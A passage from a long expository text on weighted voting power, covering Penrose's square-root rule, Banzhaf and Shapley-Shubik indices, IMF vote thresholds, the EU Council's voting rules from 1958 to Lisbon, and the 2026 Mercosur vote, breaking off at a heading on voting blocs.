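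Neither case quite matches Keynes's warning, since no group of foreign countries blocked an American proposal. But the high threshold did constrain American governments. Two administrations asked for the 2023 increase, but without Congress's consent, the votes of most other members were not enough.

### When the IMF doesn't vote

The IMF's Executive Board seldom holds formal votes because it regards them as confrontational, and it tries to talk until it reaches a consensus. This is an obvious objection to all these calculations. Leech replies that members bargain knowing how a vote would turn out, so they rarely need to hold one. He compares the IMF to a company whose managers listen to large shareholders even though ballots are rare.

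This seems broadly right. Members care a good deal about their votes, and Japan, for example, has campaigned for more. The IMF still counts votes when it has to. In April 2026 a poll of its members restored Venezuela's access to billions of dollars, according to *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (Lopez, 2026).

But Leech's reply doesn't establish that bargaining strength matches the Banzhaf index. A loan needs half of the votes, so the other members could outvote the United States and have some reason to hold out for better terms. They can't change quotas without its support, so there's little point in drafting a proposal that it is sure to reject. Much of the veto's effect is therefore probably to deter proposals, and neither the voting record nor the index can measure that.

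## The square-root rule for weighting communities of different size

The IMF bases its votes mainly on the size of each member's economy. A council of communities might instead base them on population, to give every resident the same influence over the enforcer. Penrose concluded in 1946 that a community of 1,000,000 people should then have only ten times as much power as one of 10,000, because giving it a hundred times as many votes, in proportion to its population, would favour its residents.

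### How much one resident counts

Suppose the residents of each community vote on every proposal and their delegate follows the majority. A resident's vote then changes the council's decision only if it changes the delegate's vote and the delegate's vote changes the result.

If everyone tosses a fair coin, a resident decides the community's position when all the others split evenly. In a community of three, the other two disagree in two of the four possible patterns, so the chance is 1/2. In a community of five, the other four split evenly in six of 16 patterns, so it is 3/8. In a community of *N* = 2*j* + 1 people, it is

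(2*j*)! / (*j*! × *j*! × 2²ʲ)

Stirling's formula approximates *n*! by √(2π*n*) (*n*/*e*)ⁿ when *n* is large. Substituting this and cancelling terms leaves 1/√(π*j*). Since *j* is about *N*/2, the chance is about √(2/(π*N*)).

This comes to 1 in 125 for a community of 10,000 and 1 in 1,250 for a community of 1,000,000. The large community has a hundred times as many people, but each of them is only ten times less likely to decide its position. Coin-flip votes largely cancel out, so the number of yes votes typically differs from half by about 50 in the small community and only about 500 in the large one. An exact tie is therefore ten times less likely in the large community.

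The chance that the community then decides the result in the council is its absolute Banzhaf value. In this model the two events are independent, so a resident's total influence is

√(2/(π*N*)) × the community's absolute Banzhaf value

For citizens of every community to have equal influence on the council's decisions, a community's voting power has to grow with the square root of its population. A community with 100 times the population of another should therefore have 10 times the power.

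A different argument also leads to the square root. If a community splits 5,040 to 4,960, its delegate speaks for a net 80 people, because the other votes cancel out. If everyone in a community of *N* people votes by coin flip, the average margin is about √(2*N*/π), which is about 80 votes for 10,000 people and 800 for 1,000,000. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, prove that if communities vote independently of one another, weighting each by its expected margin minimizes the average squared difference between the council's tally and the result of a direct vote of all citizens.

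Both arguments assume that delegates vote as the majority in their community wants, but Nozick's communities don't have to be democratic. If a few elders decide how a community votes, its other residents have no influence regardless of its weight, and giving it more votes because it has more people only makes the elders more powerful.

### Getting from votes to power

Penrose's law sets the ratio of power between communities, but giving them votes in that ratio doesn't guarantee that their power will match it. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give the example of a union with one state of 80 million people and eight of 10 million each. Under the law, the large state should have √8 (about 2.8) times the power of a small one.

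If votes are proportional to population, the large state has 8 of the 16 votes and a simple majority is 9. The large state has a swing in 255 of the 256 patterns of the other states' votes, all except the one where all eight small states vote no. A small state has a swing in only one of 256, when the large state votes yes and the other seven small states vote no. So the large state has eight times the votes of a small state and 255 times the power.

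If the votes are proportional to square roots, the large state has 2.83 votes to each small state's 1. Under a simple majority it then has 182 swings to a small state's 42, or 4.3 times the power. This is much closer to 2.8 but still too high.

The rest of the correction comes from the threshold. In 2004, Życzkowski and Słomczyński, in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed square-root weights for the Council of the European Union with a threshold of 62%, a plan that became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, after their university in Kraków. They later derived a formula for the threshold:

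*q* = ½ (√*N*₁ + √*N*₂ + … + √*N*ₘ) + ½ √(*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₘ)

The first term is half of all the votes, and the second is half the square root of the total population. In the union of nine states, their sum is 7.4 of the 10.8 votes. The large state then has 92 swings and each small state has 36, a ratio of 2.6.

To see why this works, consider a member with *w* votes, which has a swing when the others' yes votes fall in a range *w* votes wide, just below the threshold. If every total were equally likely, a member with twice the votes would have twice the swings, and power would be exactly proportional to votes. With coin flips in a large council, the totals follow a bell curve instead, so some totals are more likely than others. But one standard deviation from its centre, the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, so for a short stretch it is almost a straight line.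 The higher probabilities at one end of a wide range then offset the lower ones at the other, and the range's total probability is again nearly proportional to its width.

With square-root weights, the centre of the curve is half of all the votes, and the standard deviation is half the square root of the total population. The formula therefore puts the threshold exactly one standard deviation above the centre. Large members have more than their share of power if the threshold is lower and less if it is higher, as the IMF's figures showed. At the IMF, one standard deviation above half would be roughly 61% of the votes, close to the 58% and 60% that Petróczy found by trying different thresholds.

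The threshold falls as members join. It was 62% for an EU of 25 countries and 61.5% for one of 27. In a council of *M* members, it can't be lower than ½ + 1/(2√*M*), which is 72% for five members and 55% for a hundred. For councils whose populations keep changing, Życzkowski and Słomczyński suggest the simpler ½ + 1/√(π*M*), an average over all possible distributions of population.

The formula also has an advantage over a fixed percentage as a council grows. If each member votes by an independent coin flip, the chance that a proposal passes settles at about 16% under the formula, whereas it would shrink towards zero under a fixed 62% threshold. But Życzkowski and Słomczyński find no such optimal threshold for the Shapley-Shubik index, so the method suits only those who measure power by assuming independent coin-flip votes.

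### Five communities are too few

The bell-curve argument requires enough members for the totals to form a bell curve. Suppose a council has communities of 16,000, 9,000, 4,000, 1,000 and 1,000 people. Votes proportional to the square roots of their populations would be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 11. The formula gives a threshold of ½ (11 + √31), or about 8.3, so a decision needs 9 votes.

| Population | Votes | Target share of power | Banzhaf index at 9 votes | Banzhaf index at 7 votes |
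|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 4 | 36.4% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 9,000 | 3 | 27.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 18.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 8.3% |

If passing a proposal takes 9 of the 11 votes, it can lack at most 2. Either of the two largest communities can therefore block any proposal, so they have equal power even though one has nearly twice as many people as the other. The smallest communities get about a quarter less power than their target. A threshold of 7 comes somewhat closer to the targets overall, but it gives the largest community too much power.

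Square roots are rarely whole numbers, so a real council would probably also have to round its votes. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) shows that rounding can move voting power towards its target or away from it.

### Working backwards from power to votes

Calculating power from votes is fairly easy. It is harder for a council to find votes that give each member a target amount of power, partly because an exact solution often doesn't exist. Researchers call this the inverse problem.

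Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, point out that four members voting by simple majority can form only nine structurally different weighted councils. They consider four communities with 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the people. If the votes match these figures, the largest community can win with any other, and the remaining three can win together. The Shapley-Shubik index is then 50% for the largest and 16.7% for each of the others. If the votes are instead 40, 25, 25 and 10, a change of at most two for each community, the largest and smallest together have exactly half and no longer win. The index becomes 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, very close to the population shares.

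Adjusting the votes doesn't always help. Kurz and colleagues recall an example that Nozick published in 1968, in which an odd number of legislators represent groups of equal size and one more represents a smaller group. Suppose five communities of 10,000 people have 10 votes each, a sixth has 6,000 people, and a simple majority decides. If the small community has fewer than 10 votes, any three of the others have a majority without it and any two fall short even with it, so it has no power. If it has 10, it has as much power as each of the others. No number of votes gives it 60% of a larger community's power, which would match its share of a larger community's population.

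The council of five can't match power to votes either. A member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that don't. Since these two numbers add up to the total number of winning coalitions, the members' swings are either all odd or all even. At a threshold of 51, for example, there are 15 winning coalitions, and the swings are 11, 5, 5, 3 and 1. Power of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% would require swings in the ratio 8 : 5 : 4 : 2 : 1, which mixes odd and even. Doubling them would make them all even, but A would then have 16 swings, which would make it a dictator and leave the others with none.

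In large councils, one can usually get close by trial and correction. Leech starts with a guess, calculates the Banzhaf index and moves each member's votes by some fraction of the remaining error:

new votes = old votes + λ (target power − actual power)

Leech's procedure adds votes to members with less power than their target and takes votes from those with more, repeating this until the squared errors add up to less than 10⁻¹⁵. If the procedure converges, the resulting votes give each member its target power.

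The procedure may never settle in a small council. Suppose the council of five keeps its threshold of 51, wants power of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and uses λ = 1. The first correction changes the votes to 36, 30, 20, 8 and 6, and the index jumps to 36%, 28%, 28%, 4% and 4%. The second changes the votes to 40, 27, 12, 14 and 7, which gives 50% of the power to A, 16.7% each to B, C and D, and none to E. Smaller steps would change the votes more gradually, but the index would still jump whenever a coalition crossed the threshold. With fewer than nine members, Kurz and colleagues recommend listing every possible council and choosing the one closest to the target. Exact methods become slow beyond about ten members, so larger councils must rely on approximate searches like Leech's.

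Leech applied the procedure to the IMF's Board of Governors, setting each member's target power equal to its share of the 1999 votes. To have 17.55% of the power, the United States needs 14.1% of the votes when the threshold is 50% and 69.8% when it is 85%. To reach its target of 6.3%, Japan needs 6.5% of the votes at the lower threshold and 2.2% at the higher one.

No government would accept the second set of votes. It would also give the United States a veto, which the first set would not, although both sets have the same target for the index. Ontario County ran into the same problem with the town of Victor. Votes that match power to population at one threshold generally won't do so at another, so a council that uses different thresholds for instructions and amendments would need two sets of votes or would have to accept a mismatch.

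### Real elections are not coin flips

The square root in the rule depends on residents voting independently. If they did, the average margin in a community of a million voters would be 800 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Larger electorates would also have much closer results than smaller ones, because the typical percentage margin would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters.

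Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked the coin-flip model against election results. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the percentage margin in a state with *N* voters was proportional to about 1/*N*⁰·¹⁶, while the model predicts 1/*N*⁰·⁵. They found a similarly weak relation in elections to the US House and Senate, in state legislatures and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Overall, a voter's chance of being decisive was roughly proportional to 1/*N*⁰·⁹, much closer to 1/*N* than to 1/√*N*. By this estimate, a community of 1,000,000 people should have about 63 times the power of a community of 10,000.

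The explanation seems to be that events such as a recession or a scandal shift voters across a whole region or country at once, and these shifts don't cancel out as the electorate grows. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its vote didn't behave like the sum of 38 independent Vermonts. Gelman and colleagues tested the explanation by removing these shifts from the presidential vote in each congressional district. They moved every year's national result to 50–50 and reassigned the districts to states at random. In these artificial states, the exponent was 0.494, almost exactly what the square-root rule predicts.

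Those were mostly contests between candidates, while a council of communities would vote on proposals. This difference seems unlikely to make the coin-flip assumption hold. Parties adjust their platforms to win about half of the voters, but nothing similar keeps support for a proposal to limit smoke or guard a border close to 50% in every community.

### Communities of like-minded people

Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* works out how shared opinion changes the weights. A common belief about each proposal gives all residents of a community the same probability of voting yes, as in the shared-probability model. If this probability is 55% for some proposals and 45% for others, the residents split about 55 to 45 for or against. The average margin is then 1,000 votes in a community of 10,000 and 100,000 votes in a community of 1,000,000. Since the best weight is the expected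 margin, the weights should be in the ratio 1 to 100, proportional to population.

A slight lean is enough for this in a large population. A split of 50.5 to 49.5 percent gives the community of a million a margin of about 10,000, compared with 800 from chance alone. If shared opinion is weaker in larger communities, the best weight grows as a power of population with an exponent between 0.5 and 1. Kirsch notes that this could account for the American and European results.

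Influence between residents does not always have this effect. In a second model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, residents have no common belief but prefer to vote as the others do. If this preference is below a critical strength, the weights should still be proportional to the square root of population. Above it, the community as a whole leans to one side or the other, and the weights should be proportional to population. At exactly the critical strength, according to Kirsch and Langner, they should grow with the 0.75 power of population.

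The models so far cover only votes for or against. Kurz and colleagues consider choices along a scale, such as how much notice a resident must give before leaving. Each delegate argues for the position of their community's median resident, who has as many residents on one side as on the other. In a community of *N* residents, each has a 1/*N* chance of being the median, so residents of all communities have equal influence only if a community's chance of being pivotal in the council is proportional to *N*.

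How often a community is pivotal depends on how its residents' opinions are related. If those opinions are independent, the median of a large community is nearly always close to the middle of the scale, just as a large poll is more accurate than a small one. With equal votes, a community four times as large as another would be pivotal about twice as often. Large communities already have this advantage, so they need votes only in proportion to the square root of their populations. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) proves this for simple majorities in councils with many members.

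But if each community also has its own shift in opinion, shared by all its residents, the advantage nearly disappears. In populations of thousands or millions, the median varies so little by chance that even a modest shared shift outweighs that variation. Every ordering of the communities along the scale is then about equally likely, which is the assumption behind the Shapley-Shubik index. This leads to what Kurz and colleagues call the linear Shapley rule, that each community's Shapley-Shubik index should be proportional to its population. The rule holds for any threshold from a simple majority upwards, though a higher threshold requires assuming that the least enthusiastic member of the winning coalition decides the outcome. The rule still applies to power rather than voting weight, so a small council has to solve the inverse problem here too.

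They think it may be fair to assume that voters are independent in a country like the United States, where people move around a great deal. The assumption fits less well for bodies whose members have sorted themselves into like-minded groups. People in Nozick's framework also move a great deal, but they do so to live with others who share their values. Free movement would therefore make opinions within a community more alike, so the case for proportional power looks stronger in his framework than in most federations.

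How much a community's residents think alike depends on the proposal. Kirsch observes that people in a largely Catholic country may think alike about abortion but not about speed limits. Similarly, the members of a kibbutz probably agree about property, but they may be as divided as anyone else about how much smoke should be allowed to drift over a border. The council deals mainly with relations between communities, and a community's founding values may give its residents little guidance on many questions of this kind.

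### Should a constitution take opinions into account?

If expected margins are the right weights, communities of the same size may deserve different numbers of votes. A community of 10,000 that always votes unanimously has a margin of 10,000. A city of a million whose residents vote independently has an average margin of about 800, so it would get less than a tenth as many votes. This follows from the aim of reproducing a direct vote of all citizens, but it would be a bad rule for a council because it would reward conformity, and a leader could gain votes by silencing dissent. Researchers are working on the measurements such a rule would need. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025), for example, is about estimating how strongly voters influence one another, and it connects this to the best weights for a council.

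Kirsch rejects this use of the models. Constitutions should last a long time, but the links between people's opinions can change within a few years, so even perfect knowledge of them would be of limited use to the drafters. Kirsch also thinks these links are weakening in modern societies as churches, parties and unions lose influence, and that protecting small countries from large ones matters more than the reverse. For these reasons, Kirsch prefers the square root in the long run. Życzkowski and Słomczyński add that designing a rival system that accounts for the right correlations has proved difficult.

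This is a good argument against adjusting each community's votes to fit its measured opinions. It gives weaker support for modeling votes as coin flips, because that is also a statistical model of how people vote, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx note in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002).

The drafters could instead ignore what each community thinks but allow for its members' tendency to think alike. Kurz and colleagues do this by giving every community the same range of possible opinions, so they don't assume in advance that any community is more religious or conservative than another. They also argue that if residents were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the borders to give all communities the same population, and the question of weights would disappear. Communities that people founded to live differently would certainly object. Kurz and colleagues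 still accept that there may be moral reasons to treat opinions as independent even where independence is less plausible.

The choice matters considerably to the smallest members. Suppose the votes in the council of five, 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, match the communities' populations. With a threshold of 51, A has 44% of the Banzhaf index and E has 4%. Square-root weights would give A about 30% of the votes and E about 11%. With the threshold from the formula, about 74%, A's index would fall to 33% and E's would rise to 11%, though A would also gain a veto.

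The evidence suggests that giving residents equal influence requires each community's power to be much closer to proportional to its population than to the square root of its population, at least where communities form around shared values. Kirsch's wish to protect small members is a separate reason for favouring them, and it doesn't depend on how anyone votes. A council that shares this wish could act on it directly with a headcount, or with a fixed share of basic votes like the IMF's. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) derives something similar to basic votes from a model in which people influence one another across borders. When this influence is weak, the best weight is the same constant for every community plus a term that grows with the square root of its population. When it is strong and pushes all the communities towards the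 same vote, the delegates nearly always agree, so all weights work equally well.

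## Weighted voting in the Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union, made up of one minister from each member state, passes EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. Its voting rule has changed many times since 1958. The first version used a few negotiated weights and left Luxembourg with no voting power. Poland later tried and failed to persuade the other governments to adopt the square-root rule. The present version counts states and people separately, and gives Luxembourg a share of the Banzhaf index about 12 times its share of the population.

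### Luxembourg from 1958 to 1995

When the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, began in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. As Leech notes, Luxembourg seemed over-represented, since it had a quarter of West Germany's votes.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. It could have done so only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11, but the other five members all had even numbers of votes, so their total was always even. According to Felsenthal and Machover, if every member voted by coin flip, each of the three large states would have a 5 in 16 chance of casting the deciding vote, Belgium and the Netherlands would each have a 3 in 16 chance, and Luxembourg would have none.

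This rule applied to proposals from the European Commission. Other decisions also needed the support of at least four states, which gave Luxembourg a swing in one of the 32 ways the other five states could vote. If France, West Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, the measure had the required 12 votes but only three states, so Luxembourg's vote decided whether it passed.

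After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the four largest members had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2. A decision needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it was no longer null. It had a swing whenever the others cast exactly 40 votes in favour, which could come from the four largest members alone or from three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. This happened in five of the 256 ways the other eight members could vote, or about 2%, and gave Luxembourg 1.6% of the Banzhaf index.

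Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the paradox of new members, in which adding members to a voting body can increase the power of some existing ones. They found real cases in both the US Electoral College and the Council.

The governments also changed the old members' weights in 1973, which complicates that case a little. When Greece joined in 1981 with 5 votes, they left the other weights alone and raised the threshold to 45. Luxembourg's chance of deciding a vote rose again, from 2% to 5% (26 patterns out of 512). It then had as much power with 2 votes as Denmark or Ireland had with 3. The extra vote could help only if the other yes votes came to 42, and no combination of tens, fives and a single three adds up to 42.

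The same thing could happen in the council of five. If decisions need 85% of the votes, D has no power. Suppose a sixth community joins with 10 votes. A decision now needs 94 votes out of 110, so A, B and C, with 85 votes, are nine short and must win over D or the newcomer. D now has some power, even though its share of the votes has fallen.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, Luxembourg was the only member whose absolute Banzhaf value rose when the Community grew. Its value rose in 1973, 1981 and 1995, which they attribute mostly to blunders in setting the weights. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, every existing member lost absolute voting power, although Ireland's share of the Banzhaf index rose.

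For much of this period the weights mattered less than they appeared to. The Luxembourg Accords of 1966, an informal settlement, gave every member a veto in practice until the mid-1980s (Koenig and Braeuninger 1998). Luxembourg could therefore block a decision even in the years when its weighted vote could not affect the outcome. The Council adopted 40 proposals by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as the year before.

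### Nice, and Poland's square root

The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, set weights for a much larger union. The 27 members had 345 votes in total. Germany, France, Britain and Italy had 29 each, Spain and Poland had 27 each, and Malta had 3. Germany had no more votes than France despite having 23 million more people, and Poland had nearly as many as Germany with less than half the population. From 2007, a Commission proposal needed 255 votes and the support of a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favour held 62% of the population, but this condition almost never changed the result.

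Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, analysed the rules for 27 members before they came into force and found "extremely undesirable features". The weights were fairly good at giving citizens equal power. The main problem was the 74% threshold, which was so high that the Council would struggle to pass anything if members voted independently.

In 2004 the governments signed a constitution for the EU that would have replaced the negotiated weights with a double majority of states and people. It never took effect, because French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. In 2007, when the governments negotiated what became the Treaty of Lisbon to save what they could of the constitution, Poland objected to the double majority. It proposed the Jagiellonian Compromise, which would have weighted each state by the square root of its population and set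 a threshold of about 61%. Poland would have had about two-thirds as many votes as Germany. Under Nice it had almost as many, and in the population count of the double majority it would have less than half Germany's weight.

Sweden had unsuccessfully proposed square-root weights in the negotiations over Nice. In 2007 only the Czech Republic supported Poland's call for them, and it would not back a veto. Germany, which was chairing the talks, at first refused to discuss the idea but then allowed it onto the agenda of the June summit. Poland gave it up there in return for a delay in replacing the Nice rules, which stayed in force until November 2014. Any state could insist on using them until March 2017.

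Under the Lisbon rule, a proposal from the Commission passes if:

- at least 55% of the states vote for it, which now means 15 of 27
- those states have at least 65% of the EU's population

The one exception to the 65% population requirement is that a proposal passes if fewer than four states fail to support it. Germany, France and Italy together have 47% of the EU's population, so without this exception they could block any proposal.

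The exception has almost no effect on the power indices. An earlier count found that, out of 134 million possible vote patterns, only 19 coalitions of 24 states lacked 65% of the population. But the indices probably understate the exception's importance, for the same reason that the Banzhaf index understates the American veto at the IMF. A vote of 24 to 3 is very unlikely if each state flips a coin, but it may well happen after governments have spent months negotiating.

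### Power among the 27 members

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) calculates both indices for the present members using 2023 populations. The table adds each state's share of votes under square-root weights. With the right threshold, this would also be close to its share of the Banzhaf index.

| State | Population | Square-root share | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
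|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 10.1% | 12.21% | 18.14% |
| France | 15.18% | 9.0% | 10.08% | 13.60% |
| Italy | 13.12% | 8.4% | 8.77% | 11.48% |
| Spain | 10.72% | 7.6% | 7.69% | 9.27% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.6% | 6.21% | 6.64% |
| Belgium | 2.62% | 3.8% | 3.08% | 2.62% |
| Ireland | 1.16% | 2.5% | 2.30% | 1.59% |
| Luxembourg | 0.15% | 0.9% | 1.75% | 0.85% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.8% | 1.74% | 0.83% |

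Germany has 157 times as many people as Malta but only seven times its voting power on the Banzhaf index, because a proposal needs the support of 15 states as well as 65% of the population. If 14 states with at least 65% of the population vote yes, any other state can provide the fifteenth vote, so Malta's vote is worth as much as Germany's. A large population helps only when the states voting yes fall short of 65%.

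The two kinds of swing fit a simple formula. Every member's Banzhaf index is within a quarter of a percentage point of 0.56 times its population share plus 1.67 percentage points. Each state gets the 1.67 points regardless of its population, like the basic votes at the IMF. These points add up to 45% across the 27 states, while basic votes are only 5.5% of the IMF's total.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives the count of states much less importance. If each state votes by flipping a fair coin, there is a one in seven chance that exactly 14 of the other 26 states vote yes. If all states share a randomly drawn probability of voting yes, the chance is one in 27. Proposals with wide support then easily reach 15 states, and population is more often the obstacle. This brings Germany's index close to its share of the population. Malta's index falls by half but is still seven times its share.

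Whether the Lisbon rule is fair to citizens therefore depends on how far people in the same country think alike, which the last section discussed. If their opinions are independent, each country's Banzhaf index should match the square-root column. The four largest states and the seven smallest then have too much power, and the 15 from Poland down to Ireland have too little. If people in the same country tend to think alike, the Shapley-Shubik index should match population. By that standard, the Lisbon rule gives Germany and Belgium close to the right amount of power, Poland about a fifth too little, and Malta far too much.

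These figures also make the failure of Poland's campaign harder to explain by self-interest. Square-root weights would probably have given more than half of the governments a larger share of power by the Banzhaf index, yet nearly all of them opposed the idea. They had already agreed on the double majority in 2004, and reopening the question could have endangered the rest of the treaty. A square root is also hard to explain to voters. Antonakakis and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that power indices played a part in the bargaining over Nice and Lisbon, but the indices evidently didn't settle it.

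### Adding members

The requirement of 55% of states is rounded up to a whole number. It was 16 states when there were 28 members, and it fell to 15 after Britain left. Studies found that Brexit mainly benefited the large states, partly for this reason. If another state left, the requirement would still be 15, but out of 26, and the small states would gain instead.

In the first of two possible enlargements that Kovács and colleagues consider, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia join, making 33 members. The population grows by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed rises from 15 to 19, so the state requirement becomes harder to meet while the population requirement barely changes. On both indices, the largest members lose the most power, the smallest gain a little, and Latvia and Slovenia keep about the same amount. Kovács and colleagues treat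 this as a new instance of the paradox of new members, and suggest that the smallest states may have an interest in supporting enlargement.

The gain is very small, however, and the Banzhaf index shows only a gain in share, not in the chance of deciding a vote. Montenegro, which has about as many people as Malta, would have 1.80% of the index in the enlarged Council, compared with Malta's 1.74% today. If every member voted by coin flip, Malta would decide a little under 3% of votes in today's Council, and a rough estimate from the published figures puts its chance among 33 members at about the same or slightly lower. The Shapley-Shubik index is better evidence of a real gain, because it is itself a probability of deciding a vote, but it rises by only about 0.04 of a percentage point.

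In the second enlargement, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine join as well. The population is then 14.5% larger than today's, while the number of states needed rises only from 19 to 20. Every present member has a smaller share of power than it has today. Germany's Banzhaf index falls from 12.21% to 10.08%, and its Shapley-Shubik index from 18.14% to 15.62%. Ukraine ranks fifth, with 5.40% and 6.78%, just ahead of Poland.

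Ukraine's rank is based on a 2022 population estimate of nearly 41 million, which the war has made very uncertain. If Ukraine had fewer people than Poland (about 37 million), it would rank sixth.

Kovács and colleagues doubt that members would support an enlargement that reduces every member's power under the present rule. Admitting a new state requires unanimity, so any member could block it. But old members normally lose some of their share when nine others join, and governments have accepted this in every previous enlargement because they wanted other things from it. A council of communities should expect the same pressure. If it sets the number of members needed to pass a decision as a percentage, each new member can shift power between the large and small communities, sometimes only because of rounding.

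### Italy's vote on the Mercosur agreement

Most Council decisions, like most at the IMF, are made without a contested vote. Felsenthal and Machover describe the long negotiations beforehand as a series of informal straw polls. To show that voting power still matters, Antonakakis and colleagues cite a study in which it explains almost 90% of the variation in countries' shares of the EU budget between 1976 and 2001. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because large countries would receive more of the budget than small ones under almost any rule. The vote on the Mercosur trade agreement shows more directly how these straw polls work.

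The EU began negotiating a trade agreement with the Mercosur countries (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay) in 1999. Germany and Spain wanted the agreement for their exporters, while France led a group of states that feared cheap imports of beef, poultry and sugar. In mid-December 2025, CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* (2025) listed France, Poland, Italy, Ireland, Austria and Hungary as opponents, a group large enough to block the agreement. The EU postponed the signing.

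The Council voted on a South America trade accord on 9 January 2026. Twenty-one states voted in favour, five (France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland) voted against, and Belgium abstained (Blenkinsop, 2026, *EU states back record South America trade accord after 25 years*, Reuters). Italy had switched from opposing the accord to supporting it.

On the population figures above, the five opponents had 28.7% of the population. Belgium, with another 2.6%, abstained because its federal and regional governments could not agree. The thresholds count all members, so its abstention had the same effect as a no. That left the supporters with 68.7%, against the 65% they needed. Without Italy's 13.1% they would have had 55.6%, so Italy could have stopped the agreement by voting no or by abstaining.

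To win Italy over, the Commission proposed on 6 January to bring forward €45 billion of support for farmers. Italy's agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, said that the EU was now offering to increase spending on Italian agriculture from 2028 to 2034 instead of cutting it. *EU poised to secure vital Italy backing for Mercosur deal* (Blenkinsop, Payne and Vagnoni, 2026) also mentions a €6.3 billion crisis fund for farmers and a review of pesticide limits on imports. The Commission promised to cut import duties on fertilisers too.

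Italy also asked for a lower threshold for the agreement's safeguards. Under these, the Commission investigates if imports of products such as beef or sugar rise too fast or their prices fall too far, and it can then restore the old tariffs. The Council and the European Parliament had agreed in December on a threshold of 8%. Italy formally requested 5% on 7 January, according to LaPresse (2026), and the ambassadors of the member states approved it two days later. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *EU-MERCOSUR Agreement Highlights* (2026) says Italy voted yes after "requesting and obtaining" guarantees of this kind.

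Italy was probably not solely responsible for the 5%. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note to the ambassadors dated 8 January, attributes the change to further talks with the Parliament, which had wanted 5% from the start. The day before Italy made its request, a source in Brussels had also told Reuters that Italy would vote yes. The farm money came before that, so it is more likely to have changed Italy's vote. Even so, Italy might have agreed in return for less, since its manufacturers wanted the agreement and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said she had never had any ideological objection to it.

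Still, Italy had much the kind of influence over content that Napel has in mind in defending the Shapley-Shubik index. But it could not keep the gains from France, which voted against the agreement. President Emmanuel Macron said that the 5% brake, matching food safety rules and more inspections met three of France's main demands, according to the Associated Press' *Italy gives key support to EU trade deal with South American nations* (2026).

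Germany, Spain, Romania and the Netherlands each had a swing too, not just Italy. The supporters had 3.7 points to spare, so any of these states could have blocked the agreement, though the Netherlands only barely. Germany and Spain didn't want to block it, so their swings gave them no bargaining power. The smaller supporters had no swing and could have mattered only by acting with others. Malta and Luxembourg get nearly all their power from the count of states, which was never in doubt with 21 in favour.

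The same votes would have led to different results under the other rules the governments had considered. The table applies the Nice weights and the square-root weights to the present 27 members.

| Rule | Share needed | Yes share with Italy | Yes share without Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice weights | 73.9% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Lisbon, by population | 65% | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| Square-root weights | 61.6% | 71.4% | 63.0% |

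Under the Nice rules, the agreement would have failed even with Italy's support. Under the square-root rule, it would have passed without Italy, so Italy would have had little bargaining power. Poland, which voted against the agreement, had campaigned for the square-root rule in 2007 but would have been outvoted more easily under it. These are not predictions, because the governments would have negotiated differently under different rules. But they show how much Italy's bargaining position depended on the threshold as well as on its size.

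The agreement's classification mattered as much as the voting weights. The full partnership agreement needs ratification by all 27 states, which would give France a veto. The Commission therefore put the trade provisions into a separate interim agreement, which needs only a qualified majority in the Council and the consent of the European Parliament. *The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition* (Spisak, 2026) describes this as a deliberate way around national vetoes. Later in January, the Parliament voted narrowly to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether this was lawful.

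A council that directs an enforcer could have a similar dispute. If A can't get enough votes for an amendment, it may try to pass the part it cares about most as an instruction instead. The communities would then need an independent body, like the Court, to decide which threshold applies, and the enforcer would have to wait for the ruling.

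## How voting as a bloc changes power

In the Mercosur vote, the smaller supporters could have changed the result only by acting together. Council members can make such an arrangement permanent by forming a bloc, whose members always vote together and so count as one larger member. A bloc also changes the power of members outside it, sometimes more than the power of those inside. If B and C form a bloc in the council of five, D's power over instructions doubles and its power over amendments falls to zero.

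### Merging B and C

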